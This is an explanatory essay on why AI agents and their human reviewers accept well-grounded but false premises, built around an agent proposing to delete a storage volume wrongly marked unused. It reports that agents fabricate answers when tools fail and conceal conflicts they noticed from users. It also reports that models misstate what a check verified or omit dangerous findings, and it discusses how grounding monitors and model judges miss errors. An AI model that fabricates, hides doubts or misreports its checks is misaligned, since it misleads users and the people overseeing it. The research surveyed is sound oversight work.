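Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used the conjunction rule in 1994 to argue that coherence does not lead to truth. Olsson explains the point with a bird called Tweety. One person reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly, two claims that fit together badly. A third person reports that Tweety is a penguin, which resolves the conflict. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true because there is one more claim that could be wrong.

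This argument leaves out the third claim's own report. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that a larger story can be more probable than a smaller one once we count the extra evidence. In the storage case, suppose "no machine is attached to V" is true exactly when "V is unused" is. With one report for the single claim, the probability is 0.43. With an independent report for each claim, the probability that both are true is 0.69. So a detail helps if it comes with independent evidence, but a detail the agent inferred from the same entry does not come with any.

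### Agreement between AI models

A reviewer who distrusts one agent's account might ask one or more other models the same question. As with human witnesses, their agreement means little if they make the same mistakes.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little evidence that its answer is true. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimation, in which a model makes a rough guess at an unfamiliar quantity. A model's repeated guesses varied almost independently around its own average for each question. But the errors of two guesses from the same model, measured against the true value, had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For two different models, the correlation was about 0.59. Averaging many guesses from one model therefore reduces the random variation but leaves the error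 that the guesses share.

Larger comparisons also find that different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the study controlled for company and architecture.

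Random picking is too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people answering independently would tend to choose the same ones. This explains part of the agreement but doesn't make it better evidence that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but majority voting did not reliably select it.

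Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar errors. Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right, so Goel and colleagues built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers.

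Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among newer models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses. They express the loss of independence as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

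Strong and weak models had few errors in common. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, this mixed panel was not always more accurate than the three leading models alone. On one dataset, the panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On another, the panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%.

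Models can all agree and still be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. By the same formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed widely on some items, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

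Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, though their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Whatever the exact rate, no vote among the models can produce the right answer when all of them are wrong.

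The highest correlation between different companies' models comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But 0.77 is a poor measure of how much the models share, because part of the correlation comes from the method. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so two forecasters who answered 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

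In most of these tests, a model could have reached the right answer from the question and its training, and models with different weaknesses could in principle have caught one another's mistakes. Catching the mistake is harder when an agent relies on a false premise. If several models read only the inventory entry for V, the more accurately each one reads it, the more likely it is to report that the inventory lists V as unused. They would all agree even if they shared no weaknesses, because the error is in the entry.

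## What does it mean for an output to be grounded, and what do grounding checks miss?

The storage agent's plan was grounded because the context supported its claims, but one of its premises was false. Developers can measure groundedness automatically, and some of them block outputs that score too low.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, points out that a response can also be true when nothing in its sources supports it. An older study, *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2023), built test sets in which the grounded answer was always false. Giving the false answer from the context, instead of the true one it had memorized, showed that a model could use its context.

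### How a grounding check works

1. A program, usually a second language model, splits the output into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with the context and decides whether the claim follows from it.
3. It reports the share of claims that the context supports:

supported share = claims that follow from the context / all claims in the output

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), a paper on software vulnerabilities, defines "faithfulness", another common word for groundedness, as the fraction of an output's claims that are supported. An output with eight claims, six of them supported, scores 0.75.

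Tools differ at the second step. Some accept any claim that the context does not contradict, even if nothing in the context supports it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used such a tool to score answers to medical questions. Answers written from retrieved documents scored about 0.90, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict.

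### A benchmark and a deployed check

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 human-written prompts. Each contains a document, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the models that judge the answers. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole response. They also fail responses that avoid the request, because a vague answer can be fully grounded. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at the time, with 74.2%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%.

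The judges make many mistakes. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that approved every response would have agreed about 79% of the time, because people rated about that share as grounded, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded responses. The published figures imply that Gemini caught about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about two thirds.

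Companies also run grounding checks on deployed agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance for developers on Amazon's cloud, recommends a filter that scores each output against a reference context and rejects or flags anything below a threshold, which developers set higher for safety-critical uses. For complex reasoning, the guidance recommends adding a second model to check the agent's output against the original context for contradictions and unsupported claims. It advises against asking the agent how sure it is, because models can sound confident about things they have made up.

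### The storage plan's perfect score

The storage agent's plan to delete V contains six claims, which are few enough to score by hand.

| Claim in the plan | Support in the context | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V has 4,000 gigabytes | Inventory entry | Yes | Yes |
| V has been unused since March | Inventory entry | Yes | No |
| Policy allows the deletion of unused volumes | Policy | Yes | Yes |
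| Storage costs 8 cents per gigabyte per month | Price list | Yes | Yes |
| V costs $320 a month | Follows from the size and price | Yes | Yes |
| Policy allows the deletion of V | Follows from the entry and the policy | Yes | No |

All six claims are supported, so the supported share is 1, although only four of them are true. The plan would pass under the FACTS rule and at any threshold a developer could set.

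Suppose the agent had written that V is in use and that policy therefore forbids its deletion. Both statements would be true, but nothing in the context supports them, so the score would fall to 4/6, or 0.67. The FACTS rule would fail this plan, and a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would block it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges both kinds of error in the grounding checker it presents, which may flag correct statements as baseless and may miss errors that are "consistently supported by incorrect context passages".

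### What grounding checks are good for

Developers built grounding checks to catch invention, not stale data such as an outdated inventory, and the checks do help with invention. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks and made tools fail on purpose across 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Faults that returned partial data caused the most fabrication, in up to 38% of runs. A monitor that compared the agents' work with what the tools had returned, and told the agents to correct discrepancies, cut fabrications from 17.3% of runs to 10.8% and raised the share of runs that recovered correctly from 45.6% to 56.3%.

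A good score also narrows where a reviewer needs to look for errors. If the context really supports every claim in the storage plan and the reasoning is valid, a false conclusion must come from an error in one of the three documents the agent read. The inventory is the most likely of the three to have gone out of date unnoticed.

The result also depends on what the developer supplies as the reference. If the reference included output from a fresh query of the storage system, the same software would flag "V is unused" as contradicting that output. The grounding check would then work as a premise check, but someone would first have to realise that the query was worth running.

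### Documents that contradict what a model knows

The acting model might notice a false input that the checker can't. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, they wrote one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one that didn't settle the question. They also asked each model the question without a passage to find out what it already knew. Some events happened before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data ends), and others after.

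The plain prompt told models to use the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct. A second prompt, called Verify, told them to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. The table shows how often three of the models gave the false answer after reading the false passage.

| Model | Before cutoff, plain | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, plain | After cutoff, Verify |
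|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |

Prior knowledge gave GPT-5.1 some protection against false passages, but it had little such knowledge of later events and accepted nearly every false passage about them. The storage agent is in a similar position because no training data covers what a company keeps on volume V this month.

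Models did worse under the Verify prompt on events they could have known about. The prompt combined a request to check the passage with a rule that the passage takes priority. When Lai and Huang tested these two instructions separately on a set of later events, the priority rule raised acceptance of false answers and the request to check lowered it. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told models to put their own knowledge first, restored 83–99% of the answers that models had got right under the plain prompt but not under Verify. That prompt would not help the storage agent, which has no knowledge of V to put first.

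Models often answer from absurd evidence without flagging it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison, then asked nine models what the evidence showed. The models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. When prompted to be sceptical, models chose "uncertain" more often with the substitutions than without them, but the average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model. One model, given a trial of SIM cards, reasoned that the term might refer to a flat and possibly absorbable material. Reporting what a set of trials found is a legitimate task, so some of these answers followed the question as asked. But a reader would still want a warning if a study appeared to support mustard gas as a treatment.

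### False premises in questions and tasks

Models have become better at rejecting nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time on a benchmark called BullshitBench. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, lists results for 88 model configurations, which clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of such questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejecting the most. But the sentence "V is unused" is meaningful, and nothing about its wording would prompt a model to object.

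Models also correct false statements less often when the statements appear inside a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false statements, first alone and then inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they stood alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant model, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

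Two features of the design probably make these drops larger than in ordinary use. The task instructions discouraged unrequested comments. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten framings of each statement, and models needed a median of between one and four to comply, so they might comply less often with a single request. Still, many real instructions ask an agent to return only the finished document, which leaves it no obvious place to object.

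Chen and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It assigned the false words similarly low probabilities in both settings, and they conclude that it registers the error but does not act on it. A low probability does not show that the model knows a statement is false, since it can also assign one to a true but unusual statement. Still, the result suggests that the task changes how the model responds more than how it processes the text.

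Telling a model to challenge premises can produce indiscriminate objections. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one model contested none of the false premises under a standard prompt and 74% of them when told to look for them. With that instruction, it also contested 57% of sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. An objection from this model therefore raises the odds that a premise is false by a factor of only 1.3 (74/57), so a reviewer who received many of them would have little reason to read them.

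### Agents given wrong tool results

Unlike a model that answers from a fixed passage, an agent can use its tools to look again. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether this helps. They gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, and they altered what each tool returned. For example, they replaced the German chancellor's name in the search results with a former chancellor's.

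| Tool | Agent used the false result | Agent used it on items it could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without a search, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each gave the false answer about half the time. When the false result was obviously wrong, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the 14 models repeated it in 12.6% of cases.

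The agents often seemed to detect the problem. They tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, especially with code. Two Qwen models made their full reasoning available. In the runs where they then reported a wrong code result, that reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false results included a warning to the user. A reviewer who sees only the final answer therefore misses the best evidence that something is wrong.

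The source of a result also mattered. Six models accepted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls modestly reduced acceptance, from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. Unlike Lai and Huang's Verify prompt, this instruction did not tell the models that the suspect source takes priority.

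Agents can also misunderstand what a tool has checked. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that does not test whether a person could have been at the recorded places at the recorded times, then reported that the timestamps "have been verified". Agents noticed a missing tool more easily. When the benchmark removed a verification tool that the instructions required, GPT-5.5 said the tool was unavailable, Claude Opus 4.7 offered the user other options, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed.

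### How one false item spreads

Suppose the storage work takes three days. On Monday an agent reads the inventory entry, writes "V idle since March" in a summary and saves it to memory. On Tuesday a second agent reads the summary and lists V in a table of possible savings. On Wednesday a third agent proposes deleting V and cites the inventory, the summary and the table. All three citations depend on the same inventory entry, so together they provide no more evidence than that entry alone.

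A grounding check would find more support for the claim on Wednesday than on Monday. If the first agent had made up the claim, a check on Monday could have caught it, but a check on Wednesday could miss it because the claim would by then be part of the context. AWS warns that a made-up fact saved to memory "becomes ground truth for every agent that reads it next". It therefore recommends checking outputs before they enter memory and alerting any agent that may have read a bad one. The inventory entry would pass even the Monday check, because the agent reported it faithfully.

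When someone discovers the error, they also need to remove its copies. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models withdraw actions when the grounds for them disappear, includes the rule that if a source no longer holds, neither do its copies or the premises derived from it. Following this rule requires a record of where each statement came from.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how errors spread in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. Across all 95, it passed through a median of five recorded steps before the failure became visible, and in 74 runs the agents kept and reused the false item. In 68 runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or tools flagged a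 problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

An AI model annotated these runs, and people have not yet checked its work. The sample also contains only failures, so we cannot use it to estimate how often agents recover from an early mistake. Most of the errors began with the agents. Poor decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of errors, and fabrications for 26%. The storage case is harder in one respect, because nothing in the agent's context contradicts the entry for V.

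Even when a correction reaches the context, a model may give it less weight because of where it appears. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models favoured whichever evidence came first. An agent can also reinforce an error on its own. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes agents that treat their own intermediate results as confirmation of a false assumption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, similarly reports Amazon researchers' finding that the longer agents reason without checking their environment, the further their assumptions drift from it.

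Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim among cooperating agents and counted how many came to repeat it or rely on it. Their model of the process resembles the spread of an infection. If an agent reads messages from *k* colleagues who hold the claim, and each message persuades it with probability *β*, then:

chance of adopting the claim in one round = 1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

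For a group without a central coordinator, the best fit was *β* = 0.37. Three agents who hold the claim would persuade a fourth with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75, in a single round. Agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it, with a fitted chance of at most 2.5% per round in any layout. By the end, the claim had reached 98% of agents in the group without a coordinator, all agents in groups with one, and 92% and 82% of agents in two layered arrangements.

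Errors don't always get that far. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems for company work, followed failures in a contract review process, such as sending a contract to a reviewer who lacked the relevant policy. The failure persisted through approval in only six of 240 runs, because later steps could still stop it. The agents in Xie and colleagues' experiment mostly passed messages to one another, whereas later agents in a workflow with distinct stages have different information and a reason to object.

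### What the output leaves out

The supported share covers only the claims an output makes. Suppose the inventory entry for V had included a note about a backup migration planned for April, and the agent had left it out of the plan. All six claims would still have support, and the score would still be 1. The plan would also pass the FACTS rule against evasive answers, because it does everything the company asked for.

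Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this kind of omission with 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure). Four models almost always reported the dangerous finding when asked for all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. No model mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. That last result at least partly reflects the models following instructions, but the request for a work-up had not forbidden other findings.

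Shin then gave 24 of the cases to newer models. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its responses to the work-up request were usable in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96%, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and did no better than GPT-4o, so reasoning ability alone does not prevent the omission. Shin links the difference to the model's family rather than its size. Shin's untested explanation is that developers may give different weight in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers.

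GPT-4o mini omitted the danger from its reports in all 24 cases, but a second reader with a broader question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found all 24 omissions. Claude was asked to compare each report with the original description and flag any critical omission. On 24 similar cases with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts. The texts were short and stated the danger plainly, and AI models judged the results, so the recovery rate would probably be lower with long, untidy records. A second reader could find the note about the April migration if it were in the storage agent's context, but in the original example the context contains no such note.

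## Why do people accept a wrong output that is well made?

A person reviewing the storage plan can look outside the agent's context, which a grounding check cannot do. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying, often in aircraft cockpits, whether people check evidence beyond an automated aid. They found that people with a mostly reliable aid often overlook other evidence, even when it is on the screen in front of them.

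### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and to discount contrary information, or fail to seek it. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". It leads to errors of commission and omission. A person commits the first by following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Approving the deletion of volume V would be an example. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when an engineer doesn't notice that the backups have stopped because a monitoring agent failed to report it.

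Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent at six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

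| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the six where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each one was wrong.

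The aid still improved the total score. Compared with students who didn't have it, students who did gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6.2 fewer on the other twelve. But if mistakes on those twelve events were more than 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the others, the aid did more harm than good. Approval points tend to cover the actions where a mistake is most harmful, so a reviewer's reliance on an agent can do serious damage there even if it saves time on average.

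The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, and the students estimated both figures at about 82%. Students who thought it less reliable tended to make fewer errors, as did those who felt less able to hand over responsibility to it. But as a group, the students followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they believed it was wrong nearly a fifth of the time.

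Professional pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who were taking part for course credit and might not have cared. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

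Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who says they checked the storage system may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so a log of their queries would be better evidence.

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person had no measurable effect on how often students followed the aid's wrong instructions or missed events it didn't announce. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify the instructions, had no measurable effect either. Students who learned about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems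 to solve, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more.

Making people accountable has a mixed record. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

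The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US transport safety board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997), traces the grounding to a loose antenna cable. About an hour into the voyage, the ship's satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a starting point, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current.

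The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, "DR" and "SOL", on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot kept using the receiver's position as if it came from satellites. Over the next day and a half, the wind and sea pushed the ship 17 nautical miles off course. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

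The officers had several ways to check the ship's position:

| Check | What it compared | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The receiver's coordinates with the planned route | The officers copied the coordinates from the faulty receiver. |
| Map on the radar screen | The receiver's position with the planned route | The position came from the same receiver. |
| Position alarm | The receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate | Both used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. |
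| First buoy | A radar echo with the buoy's expected place | The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. |
| Second buoy | A sighting with the buoy's expected place | The officer never saw the buoy but reported that he had. |
| Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system | Its position with the receiver's | The NTSB found that nobody deliberately compared them. |
| Depth alarm | The water under the ship with a set minimum | The minimum was zero, the setting for harbours. |

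The first three checks could not have exposed the error, because each compared the receiver with itself or with an instrument that used the same readings. Similarly, when an agent writes its plan, summary and rationale from one inventory entry, the three agree even if the entry is wrong.

The captain's check was better. He repeatedly asked whether his officers had seen the buoys that marked the shipping lane, and seeing one would have confirmed the ship's position without relying on its receiver. But both reports he got relied on the receiver. The chief officer identified the first buoy from a radar echo that appeared where the receiver led him to expect one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, and he did not tell the captain this. The second officer testified that he reported the next buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

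Lookouts also reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships in the lane could not normally see, then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. According to the NTSB, he would have seen Nantucket if he had widened the radar's range from 6 miles to 12.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the receiver's position with the Loran-C position at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB doubted this, because Loran-C was correct at the site of the grounding and nothing suggested that it had malfunctioned earlier. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have remembered a routine check that he had not made that day, like the pilots who remembered cues that had not been there.

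According to the NTSB, the officers trusted the system because the receiver had worked well for three and a half years and the map gave a vivid and seemingly exact picture of the ship's position. But the NTSB also blames the equipment and the company. The installer had not connected the receiver to a loud external alarm, the autopilot did not respond to a signal that marked the data as invalid, and the cruise line had bought no formal training on the system. Better-trained officers with a louder alarm might have caught the fault within minutes, however much they trusted the map.

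### Premises in the background

The ship's officers would have needed to look at another instrument. People also miss false premises that contradict something they already know.

In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Their paper, *From Words to Meaning*, reports that this mistake, now known as the Moses illusion, occurred without time pressure and even when people knew that some of the questions might contain an error. It depended on how well the false name fitted. People noticed the error when the question named Nixon, but most missed it when the question named Moses, who, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave instructions and who has a story about water.

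The question asks for a number and takes for granted who built the Ark, so a reader searches memory for the number. Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo tested this account in *Moses Strikes Again* (1988) by changing which part of a sentence they emphasized. People noticed the error more often when the sentence emphasized the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

In 1991, Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit studied why people miss a wrong name in a question. Their experiments suggested incomplete matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if it is close enough. The results fit this explanation better than the alternatives, which were that people skipped over the name, failed to recall the story, or silently corrected the question. Accepting a close match is usually sensible, because speakers often misname things and listeners still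 need to understand them.

Knowing the subject weakens the illusion but does not remove it. Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students caught more errors in their own field than in the other, but still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

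An approval request can have the same structure. The question "Delete unused volume V to save $320 a month?" is about a deletion and a saving, and it assumes that V is unused. A reviewer who helped with the April migration could answer it without connecting it to what they know. "Is V unused?" would be more likely to remind them. But most reviewers know less than Erickson and Mattson's participants, who knew the truth about Moses and failed to use it. A reviewer who never heard about the migration has nothing to check the claim against.

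The evidence that a polished appearance makes people careless is much weaker than the evidence that they miss a false premise in the background of a sentence. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2008 that people noticed the error about Moses more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. But Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled results from more than 7,000 people and found no support for a related claim, that such fonts help people avoid tempting wrong answers to reasoning problems.

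### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

Approving a plan may take one click, while rejecting it may mean explaining why and finding an alternative. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of extra work changes people's judgments. In the study, 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had chosen it. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one.

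The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. Missing more errors in return for fewer false alarms is a bad trade for a reviewer who approves irreversible deletions, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed error may lead to the loss of the backups.

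Neither group did very well, since someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. How often participants caught an error depended on its type:

- They caught 82% of figures with a typing error, such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, for another year or another category of emissions.
- They caught 31% of figures that were wrong under the rules for what counted as a valid answer.

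Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. With the third kind, the figure could match the table and still be the wrong answer. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them and think to apply them. The storage reviewer faces a harder version of this problem because nothing on the screen contradicts the plan.

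Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong figures and 55 seconds on screens with correct ones, so the errors did not generally slow them down. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Some participants saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but this didn't affect their later judgments.

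Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would produce many more false alarms for each error caught.

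The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors people missed because an AI had supposedly provided the figure and how many they would have made anyway. Online workers also had little reason to know the rules for emissions accounting.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

If checking takes effort, an explanation might help by making it easier. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI solves a maze, a line drawn from the entrance to the exit lets a person check the solution in seconds. If the AI instead explained which features of the maze influenced it, the person would have to solve the maze again to check its answer.

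Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had tested almost exactly this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which covers five experiments with 731 people. Participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that sometimes named the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed path was highlighted, because following the path was much easier than solving the maze. Highlighting made little difference in easy mazes. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment did not, perhaps because participants could solve a maze by trying harder but could not learn emissions rules that way.

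Explanations that give people little help in checking an answer can lead them to accept wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a review, for example, highlighted words show why "positive" is a plausible label, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check whether it is correct.

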